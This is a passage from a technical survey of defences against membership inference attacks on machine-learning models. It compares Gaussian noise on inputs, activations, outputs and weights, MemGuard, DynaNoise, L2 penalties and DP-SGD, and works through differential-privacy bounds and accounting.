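Shuvo concludes that for feed-forward networks the noise layer gives a "better privacy guarantee" than the other defences in the comparison, and remarks that the attack's 46% recall is worse than random guessing. As with Shuvo's logistic regression, recall alone supports neither statement. An attack that flags 46% of members has learned nothing if it also flags 46% of non-members, but it is very good if it flags only 1% of them. The noise may have just made the model less confident about every image, so that fewer images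 of either kind looked like members, but we can't tell because the thesis gives no false positive rates.

Shuvo ranks the noise layer well ahead of the L2 penalty, with attack recall of 46% against 77% at nearly the same test accuracy. But the two models' generalisation gaps were also close, at 4.4 and 4.9 points, so an attacker who just checks whether the model's label is right would do about equally well against both.

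Kassa, Adi and Bouhaddi, in *Optimal Noise Injection on Training Data*, a 2025 proposal, choose the noise separately for each training record:

1. They train an ordinary model.
2. For each record, they look for the smallest change to its features that makes the model's prediction uncertain enough (its entropy has to reach a set threshold) without changing the predicted class. Features that matter most to the prediction may move the least. Shapley values, a way of dividing the credit for a prediction among the features, decide which those are.
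3. They train a second model on the altered records. Its loss mixes the true labels with the first model's predictions.

The published model trains only on noisy copies of the records, so an attacker who submits an original record is submitting something close to a training record but not identical to it. On the shopping and hospital data, the attack's AUC fell close to 0.5 while test accuracy stayed near that of an undefended model. Perturbing every feature equally gave less protection and reduced accuracy more.

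This is awkward evidence for Gaussian noise because the perturbation that worked was optimised, and the plain one did worse. Kassa and colleagues also report only average measures of the attack's performance, although they describe the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate as a standard benchmark. Their first model, which trained on the original data, helps label the data for the second, so it could pass on some of what it memorised.

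### What blurring does to an attacker's score

Noise on the outputs is easier to analyse. Suppose the attacker boils the model's answer about a record down to one number, such as the rescaled confidence that LiRA uses. Over many possible training runs this number varies with a standard deviation of 1. It averages 0 when the record was left out of the training data and d when it was in. The owner then adds Gaussian noise of scale σ. The two averages stay d apart, but the spread around each grows from 1 to √(1 + σ²), so the curves overlap more:

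$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2(1+\sigma^2)}}\right) \qquad \text{TPR at 0.1\% FPR} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}} - 3.09\right)$$

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and such a variable exceeds 3.09 with probability 1 in 1,000.

For a record with d = 2, noise of scale 1 lowers the AUC from 0.92 to 0.84 and the true positive rate from about 14% to 5%. That is a real gain, since the attacker loses two thirds of their most confident hits. The gain depends heavily on the record, though. This table gives the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.1%:

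| Distance between averages, d | No noise | σ = 1 | σ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (ordinary record) | 13.8% | 4.7% | 0.5% |
| 4 (unusual record) | 81.9% | 39.7% | 1.7% |
| 8 (outlier) | over 99.9% | 99.5% | 12.5% |

Noise that protects ordinary records well does not usefully protect outliers, and an average over all records would hide this. If 99 records in every 100 were ordinary and one was an outlier, noise of scale 1 would cut the overall true positive rate from 14.7% to 5.6% but leave the person whose record is the outlier as exposed as before.

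Making the outlier as hard to detect as the ordinary record was without noise takes noise of scale 3.9, which makes many correct predictions wrong. In a two-class model the rescaled confidence is the model's score, and a negative score means the wrong answer. Suppose the model gives the right answer for a new record a probability of 88%, which is a score of 2. Noise of scale 1 flips the answer about 2% of the time, and noise of scale 4 flips it 31% of the time. To know how much noise is enough, the owner also has to know how large the distance d can get for the most exposed record, which is why proofs of privacy start by limiting d.

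### A proof about the average record

The toy model assumes normal distributions. *Modelling and Quantifying Membership Information Leakage in Machine Learning* (Farokhi and Kaafar, 2020) proves a more general result about adding noise to a model's weights.

They imagine a universe of N records from which the owner picks n at random to train on, with every record equally likely to make the cut. The attacker sees all the trained weights and has one record from the universe in hand. Farokhi and Kaafar measure leakage by mutual information, which says how much the weights reveal, on average, about whether that record was in the training set. They also define a second quantity that is easier to compute. It compares the distribution of trained models when the record was in with the distribution when it was out:

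$$\rho_{KL} = \mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}(p_{in}\,\|\,p_{out}) + D_{KL}(p_{out}\,\|\,p_{in})\big]$$

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. It is zero only when they are the same. The mutual information is at most a quarter of ρ_KL.

The theorem shows that both measures fall as the owner adds more zero-mean Gaussian noise to the trained weights. The noise must be independent of the data, but the model need not be simple or its loss convex. The direction of the result is unsurprising, because noise that is independent of the data cannot add information about it.

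Two of Farokhi and Kaafar's statements need correcting before use. As printed, their theorem linking leakage to attacks caps the attacker's probability of success at half the square root of ρ_KL. That can't be right, because the cap is zero when nothing leaks, but an attacker who flips a coin still succeeds half the time. The proof does hold as a cap on the attacker's advantage. They also state that a little noise reduces leakage in proportion to the noise's scale. The identity behind the proof uses the noise's variance, so the reduction is proportional to the square of the scale, and small noise reduces leakage less than the theorem suggests.

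In the toy model, ρ_KL is d²/(1 + σ²), so noise of scale 0.1 reduces it by only 1%. For the ordinary record, noise of scale 1 halves ρ_KL from 4 to 2 and lowers the cap on advantage from 1 to 0.71, while the best possible attacker's true advantage falls from 0.68 to 0.52. For the outlier, the cap falls from 4 to 2.8, but both values are uninformative because advantage can never exceed 1.

Farokhi and Kaafar acknowledge that their measure is an average and that outliers need a different one, which they leave to future work. Their noise experiment was also small, using a linear regression fitted to 30 people from the 1994 US census to predict income from five features. Adding more noise to the weights reduced both the measured leakage and the advantage of a loss-threshold attack. They do not report how the noise affected the predictions.

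### Disturbing only the answers

An owner who has already trained a model may not want to change its weights. Shuvo's noise layer would not help in that case, but adding noise to the outputs requires no retraining.

*MemGuard*, by Jia, Salem and colleagues, is the best-known output defence. It avoids flipped labels by perturbing the probabilities a classifier returns without changing the most likely class. The defender first trains their own membership classifier as a stand-in for the attacker's. For each query, MemGuard searches for the smallest change to the probabilities that leaves this stand-in at exactly 50–50. It applies the change with probability p and otherwise returns the original probabilities. A budget for average distortion, written ε, sets p and is unrelated to the ε of differential privacy.

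Jia and colleagues tested MemGuard on location records, the Texas hospital data and images of tissue from patients with colorectal cancer. Without a defence, the best attacks were right 81%, 74% and 63% of the time, respectively. On the location data, an average distortion of about 0.8 (the maximum is 2) reduced every attack to random guessing, including two that accounted for the defence, one by training on perturbed answers and the other by rounding the probabilities. The result supports using noise to hide membership, but not specifically Gaussian noise, because MemGuard's noise vector is carefully chosen and random perturbations gave a worse trade-off in the same experiments.

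Forough and Haddadi (2025), in *Dynamic Probabilistic Noise Injection for Membership Inference Defense*, use true Gaussian noise. Their method, DynaNoise, adds more of it to the answers that they expect to leak most. With k classes and a prediction whose entropy is H, the noise on the logits has variance

$$\sigma(q)^2 = \sigma_0^2\left(1 + c\left(1 - \frac{H}{\log k}\right)\right)$$

DynaNoise adds noise with the base variance σ₀² to a completely undecided prediction and 1 + c times that variance to a completely confident one, because confident predictions are the ones that reveal members. It then divides the noisy logits by a temperature above 1, which flattens the probabilities, and returns the result. In the table below, SST-2 is a set of sentences labelled by sentiment, and ImageNet-10 is a set of photographs in ten classes.

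| Data | Model accuracy | LiRA accuracy | Shadow-model attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 78.8% → 78.1% | 61.0% → 53.4% | 63.9% → 50.5% |
| ImageNet-10 | 79.6% → 79.6% | 57.2% → 56.0% | 58.2% → 55.5% |
| SST-2 | 86.4% → 86.1% | 53.6% → 50.2% | 55.7% → 50.0% |

The models lost hardly any accuracy, and on two of the data sets the attacks' success fell most of the way to chance. There are good reasons to doubt that the noise caused this drop.

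On SST-2, four of the six attacks scored exactly 50.00%. An attacker with no information would normally score slightly above or below that, but an attack that labels every record the same way scores exactly half on a balanced test. One of the attacks labels a record a member if the model's confidence is above 0.9, a threshold fixed in advance. Once the defence has flattened the model's output probabilities, this attack would probably label every record a non-member, but a real attacker would lower the threshold.

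The shadow-model attack and LiRA had a similar handicap, because Forough and Haddadi trained the attacker's shadow models without the defence. An attacker who knew about DynaNoise could apply the same noise and temperature to their own models. Forough and Haddadi's version of LiRA also used only five shadow models and pooled their losses, which removes the record-by-record comparison that makes the attack strong.

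Their parameter sweeps support the same conclusion. Changing the size of the noise affected the attacks only slightly, while raising the temperature affected them more. The same temperature rescaling had only modestly weakened Shokri and colleagues' attack.

### Asking the same question again

The main criticism of output noise is that an attacker can repeat a query and average the answers. If the noise is fresh each time, averaging m answers reduces its variance to 1/m. The natural spread between training runs does not average out, because the attacker is always querying the same model. In the toy model, noise of scale 1 cuts the true positive rate on an ordinary record from 13.8% to 4.7%. Averaging ten queries raises it to 11.8%, and averaging a hundred raises it to 13.6%.

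DynaNoise's temperature does not stop an attacker from averaging out the noise over repeated queries. The logarithm of the ratio between two returned probabilities is the difference between their noisy logits, divided by the temperature. Averaging these logarithms therefore recovers the differences between the model's original logits up to a constant factor. Forough and Haddadi accept that repeated queries could defeat the method, and assume that they are rare or not allowed.

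MemGuard would have a subtler version of the problem if it decided at random, separately for each query, whether to add noise. Suppose the budget is 0.4 and an attacker sends the same query 100 times, getting one answer 41 times and another 59 times. The distance between the two answers is 1.0, so the attacker can infer that MemGuard adds noise to this record's answer with probability 0.4/1.0 = 0.4. The answer that came up 59 times is therefore almost certainly the true one.

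MemGuard, by Jia and colleagues, always gives the same record the same answer. It rounds the record's features, computes a hash (a fixed scramble) of the result and uses the hash to seed the coin flip. The rounding stops an attacker from getting a new flip by changing the record very slightly. Forough and Haddadi suggest storing answers for the same purpose, as well as limiting the number of queries per record and watching for suspicious runs of similar queries. These measures stop attackers from gaining anything by repeating a query exactly. An attacker can still change the record just enough to get a new random draw, though the true answer will then be slightly different.

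Another reply is to pay for each query with more noise. *Sampling Attacks* tests a defence that shrinks any long vector of logits to a maximum length S and then adds Gaussian noise. By its formula, the noise needed for a given privacy budget ε is

$$\sigma \ge \frac{S\,q}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}$$

where q is the number of queries, so allowing a hundred queries takes a hundred times the noise. The noise levels that the models could tolerate, defined as keeping at least 80% of their original accuracy, gave values of ε from about 500 to 10,000 even for a single query. Those guarantees are vacuous. The noise still offered good protection against two simple attacks, but neither attack tried to average it away.

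The owner can also draw the noise once and keep it in the weights, as Farokhi and Kaafar do. Repeating a query then returns the same answer, so the attacker cannot average out the noise. But the same error affects every user's predictions for as long as the model is in service.

### The labels still leak

Rounding, hashing and query limits do not help with what the defence leaves untouched. MemGuard never changes the predicted class, so an attacker who accuses every correctly labelled record does as well as before. The accuracies that Jia and colleagues report for their undefended models show how well this would work on an equal mix of members and non-members:

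| Data | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Best attack tested, no defence | Label check, with or without MemGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 100.0% | 60.3% | 81.1% | 69.8% |
| Hospital | 100.0% | 51.6% | 74.0% | 74.2% |
| Tissue images | 99.0% | 72.0% | 63.3% | 63.5% |

On the hospital and tissue data, this crude attack matches the best of the attacks that MemGuard reduced towards chance. MemGuard in effect hides the probabilities, which this attack doesn't need. Kassa and colleagues cite earlier work by Song and Mittal, which similarly concluded that models with noisy outputs can remain open to attacks that use only the labels.

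An attacker who sees only labels can also learn more than whether each prediction is correct. The attack in *Sampling Attacks* makes many slightly altered copies of a record, by adding Gaussian noise to an image's pixels or flipping a few yes-or-no features, and counts the labels the model gives them. The model is probably confident about a record that keeps its label across most copies, so the counts can stand in for the missing probabilities. With 100 copies per record, the attack's AUC on the location data was 0.89, the same as for an attacker who could see the probabilities. On the hospital data it was 0.63 against 0.64, but on CIFAR-100 images it was 0.66 against 0.78. With ten copies the attack was weaker on every dataset, so query limits offer some protection.

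*Sampling Attacks* randomises the labels as well, returning the model's real label three quarters of the time and a random other class otherwise. With this defence, the attack's AUC on the location data fell from 0.89 to 0.80. By the paper's formula, the defence would also cut that model's accuracy from 61% to about 46%.

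## The case for demanding a proof: why noise alone guarantees nothing

The evidence for MemGuard and DynaNoise comes from testing them against attacks. Such tests can show that a model leaks at least a certain amount, but they can't rule out that a better attack would find more. *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (2026) notes that in audits, an attack's scores give a lower bound on the privacy parameter, whereas a differential privacy guarantee constrains every possible test.

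People who demand a proof want that upper limit. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a practical guide to private training, notes that researchers sometimes deem a model private because it withstands tests such as membership inference. MemGuard's models would have met that standard until attacks used their predicted labels.

### The limit on every attack

Let T again be the set of trained models that would lead an attacker to accuse the target of being a member. Applied to T, the definition of differential privacy gives the limit

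$$\text{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\text{FPR} + \delta$$

Applying it to the models that lead to no accusation, with the two data sets swapped, gives another:

$$\text{TPR} \le 1 - e^{-\varepsilon}\,(1 - \delta - \text{FPR})$$

At ε = 8, δ = 0.00001 and a false positive rate of 0.1%, the first limit is above 100% and the second is 99.97%, so the guarantee does not rule out an almost perfect attack.

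That is too pessimistic about Gaussian noise. An algorithm that uses it satisfies a whole family of (ε, δ) pairs at once, and quoting one pair throws the rest away. Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, proposed keeping the full trade-off curve, which gives the best possible true positive rate at every false positive rate. Their version for Gaussian noise has one parameter, μ. It promises that detecting a record is at least as hard as telling, from a single draw, whether a normal variable with standard deviation 1 has mean 0 or mean μ. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the limit is

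$$\text{TPR} \le \Phi(\mu - 3.09)$$

This is the formula from the toy model of output noise, with μ in place of d/√(1 + σ²). In the toy model, that ratio varied between records and could be very large for an outlier. Here μ is an upper bound that holds for every record.

*Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025) lists the μ that corresponds to common values of ε. The table uses the paper's values for δ = 0.00001, and the limits on the true positive rate are for a false positive rate of 0.1%.

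| ε | μ | TPR limit from the (ε, δ) pair alone | TPR limit from the full curve | Largest possible advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.27% | 0.24% | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.74% | 0.48% | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 5.5% | 1.5% | 0.35 |
| 8 | 1.67 | 99.97% | 7.8% | 0.60 |
| 10 | 2.00 | over 99.99% | 13.8% | 0.68 |

At ε = 1 the simple formula is nearly as good as the curve. At ε = 8 the formula is useless, while the curve still limits the true positive rate on the most exposed record to 7.8%. For comparison, LiRA identified 8.4% of members at the same false positive rate on undefended CIFAR-10 models, averaged over all the pictures. Gomez and colleagues found the same contrast in a real training run with ε = 8. At a false positive rate of 10%, the (ε, δ) pair alone allowed a true positive rate of 99.95%, while the run's exact curve allowed 61%.

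This does not make ε = 8 strong protection. Dong and colleagues consider a μ of 0.5 reasonably private and a μ of 1 borderline. The curve applies only when the owner knows that the algorithm follows it. If all anyone knows about an algorithm is a single (ε, δ) pair with ε = 8, the 99.97% figure still applies.

The limit on attackers' advantage also limits overfitting, because the generalisation gap equals the advantage of Yeom and colleagues' crude attacker. The largest possible advantage at ε = 1 is 0.11, so a classifier trained with that guarantee can't have an expected gap of more than 11 percentage points.

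### Attackers who know more, now or later

The limit holds however the attacker chooses T, even if they have unlimited computing power or a method that nobody has invented yet. Kulynych and Honkela (2026), in *On Choosing the $\mu$ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy*, define the attacker as someone who knows every training record except the target's. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, the paper that introduced DP-SGD in its standard form, also let the attacker see the model's weights and control the rest of the training data. They point out that such control cannot always be ruled out when the data is crowdsourced.

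The guarantee also holds whatever the owner does with the model afterwards. If the owner compresses it, adapts it to another task or publishes it on the internet, the original models that would lead to an accusation after those steps still form a set T, so the limit already covers them. Dong and colleagues prove this property, known as post-processing, for the whole trade-off curve. Slides from Harvard University call a guarantee "future-proof" if it doesn't depend on what anyone knows, now or later. Noise on a model's answers, by contrast, protects nobody once the weights leak.

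Membership is also the hardest thing to hide. Gomez and colleagues explain that the same curve limits attacks that fill in a missing attribute or reconstruct a whole record, with the attacker's chance of success without the model replacing the false positive rate. If μ is 1 and someone could guess a patient's diagnosis correctly 1% of the time without the model, they could do so at most 9.2% of the time with it.

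The guarantee covers one record, but one person may have several. In the Texas hospital data, each record is a stay, so a patient admitted ten times has ten records. Dong and colleagues show that μ grows in proportion to the number of records, so a μ of 0.27 for one stay becomes 2.7 for all ten. The limit on the true positive rate then rises from 0.24% to about 35%. An owner who wants to protect patients has to treat all of a patient's stays as one record and add enough noise to hide them together.

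### Sensitivity and the Gaussian mechanism

To prove any of these limits, the owner needs to know how much one record can matter. The sensitivity of a computation f is the largest distance between its results on any two data sets that differ in one record:

$$\Delta = \max_{D, D'} \|f(D) - f(D')\|_2$$

Suppose a hospital publishes the average age of 1,000 patients and treats anyone over 100 as 100. Replacing one patient changes the average by at most 0.1 years, so Δ = 0.1.

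The Gaussian mechanism adds normal noise of scale σ to each number in the result. The published result follows a normal distribution with the same spread whether or not the target's record is included, and the centres of the two distributions are at most Δ apart. That distance is at most Δ/σ in units of the noise scale, which is how Dong and colleagues prove that the mechanism satisfies the Gaussian curve with μ = Δ/σ. For the average age, a μ of 0.27 requires noise of scale 0.1/0.27, or about 0.37 years. This gives the hospital an ε of about 1 and an average accurate to within a year.

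Many papers and courses use an older formula for the noise:

$$\sigma = \frac{\Delta\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}$$

At ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the older formula gives noise of 4.8Δ, while the exact calculation needs only about 3.7Δ. *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (Balle and Wang, 2018) derived the exact condition and showed that the older formula also gives too little noise when ε is large, which is a worse fault than giving too much. The formula's proof covers only ε below 1. Any Gaussian mechanism with a large ε and a small δ needs noise of at least Δ/√(2ε), which shrinks more slowly as ε grows than the noise the formula gives. *Reviewing and Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (2019) found many studies that had used the formula where it fails to deliver the stated guarantee.

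*Sampling Attacks* used this formula for its noisy outputs, with values of ε from about 500 to 10,000. At ε = 500 and δ = 0.00001, the formula gives noise of 0.0097Δ, but Balle and Wang's bound requires at least 0.032Δ, so the true ε of those defences is larger than the paper reported. The guarantees were already vacuous at such large ε, so the mistake changes little there, but it would matter to an owner who trusted the formula at ε = 10.

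### One gradient of length 50

Noise without a sensitivity bound does not guarantee privacy. Suppose the owner adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1 to the sum of a batch's gradients, and one unusual record has a gradient of length 50. An attacker who knows the other records can subtract their gradients and measure what remains in the direction of the unusual record's gradient. The result is about 50 if the record was in the batch and about 0 if it was not. If the attacker guesses that the record was in the batch whenever the result exceeds 25, they will be wrong less than once in 10¹⁰⁰ attempts.

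Suppose the owner first shrinks the gradient to length 1. The attacker's measurement then averages 1 with the record and 0 without it, still with a standard deviation of 1. The best possible guess is right 69% of the time. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the attacker finds the record 1.8% of the time, or 0.23% if the noise has a standard deviation of 4.

Raising the noise to suit a gradient of length 50 would protect this record but not one whose gradient has length 500. Abadi and colleagues note that nothing limits the size of a gradient in advance. The owner can't safely set the noise from the longest gradient in the training data, because that length depends on the private records and may reveal that an unusual one is present.

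An attacker who sees only the finished model has a harder task than the one in this example, since they don't observe each update. Noise without clipping may well confuse them, but the owner can't give the person with the unusual record a numerical limit on the privacy risk.

### DP-SGD step by step

DP-SGD repairs this by forcing every gradient to obey a bound. In Abadi and colleagues' version, each training step works as follows:

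1. **Sample.** Each of the N training records joins the batch independently with probability q. The expected batch size is L = qN.
2. **Clip.** The computer works out each record's gradient g separately and replaces it with g / max(1, ‖g‖/C). A gradient longer than C shrinks to length C, and a shorter one stays as it is.
3. **Add noise and average.** The computer adds up the clipped gradients, adds Gaussian noise of scale σC to every coordinate, and divides the total by L. Here σ is the noise multiplier, which measures the noise in units of the clipping bound.
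4. **Update.** The weights move a little in the opposite direction of this noisy average.
5. **Account.** A separate program, the privacy accountant, adds the step's privacy cost to a running total.

Each record's gradient has to be clipped before averaging. Ordinary training often clips the batch average to keep training stable, but one record could still change that average by up to 2C. With per-record clipping, adding or removing a record changes the average by at most C/L. Replacing a record can change it by twice that, so a careful statement of ε includes which kind of change it covers.

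Accounting is needed because each record takes part in many steps, and each step reveals a little more about it. Consider a run from Abadi and colleagues' paper with q = 0.01, σ = 4 and 10,000 steps, which amounts to 100 passes through the data. Kulynych and Honkela's conversion puts a single noisy step at ε ≈ 0.93 for δ = 0.00001, if the record is certain to be in the batch. The total depends on how cleverly the owner adds up the steps:

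| Method of adding up 10,000 steps | Total ε | Total δ |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum, ignoring the random sampling | about 9,300 | 0.1 |
| Plain sum, counting the random sampling | about 150 | 0.001 |
| Strong composition theorem, with sampling | 9.34 | 0.00001 |
| Moments accountant | 1.26 | 0.00001 |

The four rows describe the same training run with the same noise, and only the proof improves. Random sampling helps because each record is used in only about one step in 100, and an attacker doesn't know which steps. The strong composition theorem uses the fact that the noise sometimes points towards the right answer and sometimes away from it, so the total ε grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps. Abadi and colleagues' moments accountant goes further by tracking the whole distribution of the privacy loss, the logarithm of how much more likely an output is with the record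 than without it. Increasing the training from 100 passes to 400 roughly doubles its total ε, to 2.55.

Accounting methods calculate the privacy limit for an attacker who sees every noisy update. The finished model is a function of those updates, so the same limit applies to it by post-processing.

Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Closed-Form Noise Calibration Against Membership Inference for Random-Allocation DP-SGD*, reduced the accounting to one line for a variant in which every record joins exactly one randomly chosen step in each pass through the data. With M steps per pass and E passes, no attacker in the coin-flip game can be right more often than

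$$\frac12 + \frac14\sqrt{\left(1 + \frac{e^{1/\sigma^2}-1}{M}\right)^{E} - 1}$$

For σ = 4, M = 100 and E = 100, this is 56.5%. In their experiments, every attack stayed below the limit. Attacks on an image classifier did little better than chance, but the best attack on a linear model came close to the exact accuracy their theory allows. Owners therefore can't assume the real leak is always far below the proved limit. Gomez and colleagues report something similar from audits in which the attacker chooses the entire training set, where attacks nearly reach the accountants' figures. A tighter proof would need assumptions about the data.

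### How a proof can fail to apply

A proof covers the algorithm as written, and the owner's program may differ from it. Ertan and van Dijk's proof excludes batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales each record's values using the other records in the batch. With it, a record could affect the other records' gradients, and clipping would no longer limit its influence. They also divide by a fixed, public batch size, since the true size depends on who is in the data.

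The sampling condition is easier to violate. The US standards agency NIST points out that the analysis of DP-SGD requires batches drawn uniformly at random. Most analyses assume that each record joins each batch independently, but training programs commonly shuffle the data and go through it in order. Abadi and colleagues also built batches from a shuffled list, although their analysis assumed independent draws. Ertan and van Dijk's variant avoids this mismatch by analysing a procedure that uses each record once per pass.

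Choosing the settings also weakens privacy. An owner who trains ten models on the private data and publishes the best has used the data ten times, and Abadi and colleagues explain that the privacy accounting has to include this. They also advise setting the clipping bound to the median length of the unclipped gradients, which requires another look at the data. The slides for the University of Waterloo's *Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (2024) instead recommend a bound that doesn't depend on the data, and suggest 1.

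These conditions are strict, but anyone can check them by reading the program. An owner who relies on failed attacks has no similar conditions to check.

### Noise on the inputs

*Privacy in Deep Learning* (2020) describes adding noise to the gradients as the widely used approach to private deep learning. Noise in the other four places can also support a proof in principle, but the amount needed explains why few people use it that way.

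A CIFAR-10 image is a list of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, one for each of three colours at each of 1,024 pixels. If the owner replaces an all-black image with an all-white one, every number changes by 1, so the sensitivity is √3072, or about 55.4. For ε near 1 and δ = 0.00001, the older formula gives σ ≈ 268 and the exact calculation gives about 205. Either way, the noise added to each number would have a standard deviation more than 200 times the range from black to white.

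This is the noise needed for a single noisy copy of each image. If training adds fresh noise in every pass, the copies together reveal more about the image, because averaging 100 of them cuts the noise to a tenth. Keeping the same guarantee over 100 passes would take noise of about 2,050. The owner can avoid that by making one noisy copy, discarding the originals and training on the copy for as long as they like. But the copy would be nearly useless for training, because even averaging all 5,000 training images of one class would leave noise of about 2.9 on each pixel, nearly three times the full range of brightness.

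Experiments with input noise use scales of about 0.01 to 0.25, which leave the picture recognisable. At 0.25, μ is about 222 for the black and white images, and the corresponding ε is about 25,500. Those images are an extreme pair, but more ordinary pairs are also easy to tell apart. Two images that differ by only 0.1 in every number are 5.5 apart, which gives a μ of 22 at the same noise scale, far beyond the point where detection is certain.

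These figures assume that the attacker can see the noisy images, but a real attacker sees only a model trained on them. Training may destroy much of the information, and noise of scale 0.1 may weaken real attacks by acting as a regulariser. The calculation shows only that noise of that scale guarantees nothing on its own. Pixel noise also leaves the image's label unchanged, so the owner would have to randomise the labels too for a proof to cover the whole record.

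### Activations and outputs

Noise on the activations gives no guarantee by itself, because nothing limits how large an activation can be and the layers before the noise still learn from the exact record. Shuvo's noise layer has both problems, and it is also switched off when the attacker queries the model. To get a proof, the owner could train the early layers on public data, freeze them, clip each record's activations to length 1, and add noise once. Replacing a record could then change the activations by at most 2, so a μ of 0.27 would require noise with standard deviation 7.4 on every coordinate of a vector whose length is at most 1. The later layers could use the result without weakening the guarantee, but it may contain little useful signal. The labels would again need their own noise.

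Output noise has to hide the effect of any one record, which without further assumptions could change a prediction from complete confidence in one class to complete confidence in another. Those two lists of probabilities are √2 apart, so a single answer at ε ≈ 1 needs noise of scale 5.2, on numbers between 0 and 1. With the Gaussian curve, the noise has to grow only with the square root of the number of queries, so a hundred queries need ten times as much, or 52. *Sampling Attacks* instead increases the noise in proportion to the number of queries. Noise on the outputs would at least protect the labels as well as the probabilities, because the label would come from the noisy answer.

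One practical way to prove privacy for outputs is to change the training. In PATE, which Aerni and colleagues mention as an option when public data is available, the owner splits the private records into separate groups and trains one model on each. The models then vote on the label of each public record, and the owner adds noise to the vote counts. One private record can influence only one model, which can move one vote from one class to another, so the sensitivity is again √2. But noise of 5.2 matters much less on a count of, say, 250 votes than on a probability. Even the noise of 52 needed for 100 questions leaves a clear majority intact. The owner then trains a final model on the public records with these labels and publishes it. By post-processing, this model can answer any number of queries with no further privacy loss.

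### Noise on the finished weights

Adding noise once to a finished model would be the simplest defence, and it needs no accounting for steps or queries. Farokhi and Kaafar proved that such noise always reduces the average leak, but to limit the leak for every record, the owner has to know how far one record can move the final weights.

Nobody has a useful bound on how far one training record can move a neural network's finished weights. Abadi and colleagues considered adding noise scaled to the worst case and rejected it because it "would destroy the utility of the learned model". Suppose the owner scales the finished weight vector down to length R whenever it is longer, which caps the sensitivity at 2R. A μ of 0.27 then requires noise with a standard deviation of 7.4R on each weight. In a network with a million weights, a typical weight has a size of at most about R/1,000, so the noise would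 be more than 7,000 times as large.

The cap of 2R is so loose because it allows one record to reverse the whole model, which no single record does in practice. For simpler models, such as logistic regression with an L2 penalty, theorems limit how far one record can move the weights, and the limit gets tighter as λ grows.

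## What an L2 penalty can and cannot add to a proof

In a proof of privacy, an L2 penalty only limits how far one record can move the weights. The owner can scale noise to that limit, but without noise the limit guarantees no privacy, whatever the value of λ.

### The penalty without noise

Suppose training involves no randomness at all, so that it starts from fixed weights and uses every record at every step. A data set D then always produces the same weights w. Replace one record, and the new data set D′ always produces some other weights w′. Now let T, in the definition of differential privacy, be the set that contains only w. Training on D gives a model in T with probability 1, and training on D′ does so with probability 0. The definition requires

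$$1 \le e^{\varepsilon} \times 0 + \delta$$

so δ has to be 1, which permits any leak whatsoever.

A larger λ usually brings w and w′ closer together, but the argument holds as long as they differ at all. In *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization*, Chaudhuri, Monteleoni and Sarwate (2009) made the same point about classifiers trained with a penalty, that publishing the exact solution is not differentially private for any ε.

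The argument also describes an attack. Someone who knows the training program and every record except the target's can train one model with the target and one without, then identify every time which of them matches the published weights. Few real attackers know that much, so a penalty can still weaken the attacks that researchers run.

### Why the random order of training doesn't help

Ordinary training involves some randomness, because the computer shuffles the records and usually starts from random weights. This randomness should not be assumed to provide the noise that a privacy proof needs.

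Shuffling 10,000 records can produce a huge but finite number of orders, so training from fixed starting weights can end at only finitely many weight vectors. Replacing one record changes the list of possible endings, usually so much that the old and new lists have nothing in common. In that case, if T is the old list, the probability of ending in T is again 1 before the replacement and 0 after it. This isn't a practical attack, because nobody could write out such a list, but it means that shuffling alone doesn't provide a guarantee.

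Random starting weights give the final weights a smooth spread, but an L2 penalty can remove it. If the loss has a single minimum, every run moves towards it wherever it starts. With a learning rate of 0.1 and λ = 0.01, each step on the full data set shrinks the distance between two runs by at least 0.1%, so a distance of 1 falls below 0.00005 after 10,000 steps. One record can move the minimum by far more than that.

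Hyland and Tople (2019), in *An Empirical Study on the Intrinsic Privacy of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, tried to measure how much privacy the randomness of SGD gives. They trained models on four data sets with many random seeds and on slightly different versions of the data. Changing the seed almost always moved the weights more than changing a record did. They treated the spread between seeds as if it were Gaussian noise and calculated the ε it would give. For logistic regression, ε was between 3.95 and 23.10 using a proved sensitivity bound, and between 1.25 and 4.22 using the largest change they had observed. For neural networks, it was above 40.

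These figures describe the data sets but don't guarantee privacy. The spread between seeds may not be Gaussian, and the largest change seen in a sample of experiments may not be the largest possible. Hyland and Tople also computed a single standard deviation across all the weights. If changing the seed barely moves the model in the direction an unusual record pushes it, that record is exposed even though the overall spread is large. They acknowledge that the formula they used doesn't hold for ε above 1, and every value here is above 1.

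### How far one record can move the weights

The penalty becomes useful when the owner wants to add noise to the finished weights. For a class of simpler models, Chaudhuri and colleagues derived a limit on how far one record can move them. Write the training objective as

$$F_D(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(w; x_i) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|_2^2$$

The proofs assume that each record's loss ℓ is convex (its graph is shaped like a bowl, with no separate valleys), that no record's gradient is longer than some constant L, and that training finds the exact minimum. Logistic regression meets the first two conditions with L = 1 if no record's feature vector is longer than 1.

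The L2 penalty makes the objective strongly convex, so the slope grows by at least λ for every unit the weights move away from the minimum.

1. Let w be the minimum for D and w′ the minimum for D′. The slope of F_D is zero at w, so at w′ its length is at least λ‖w − w′‖.
2. The slope of F_D′ is zero at w′. The two objectives differ in only one record, whose loss counts for 1/n of the average.
3. The slope of F_D at w′ is therefore just the difference between the old record's gradient and the new one's, divided by n. Each is at most L long, so the slope is at most 2L/n.
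4. Putting the two together gives λ‖w − w′‖ ≤ 2L/n, or

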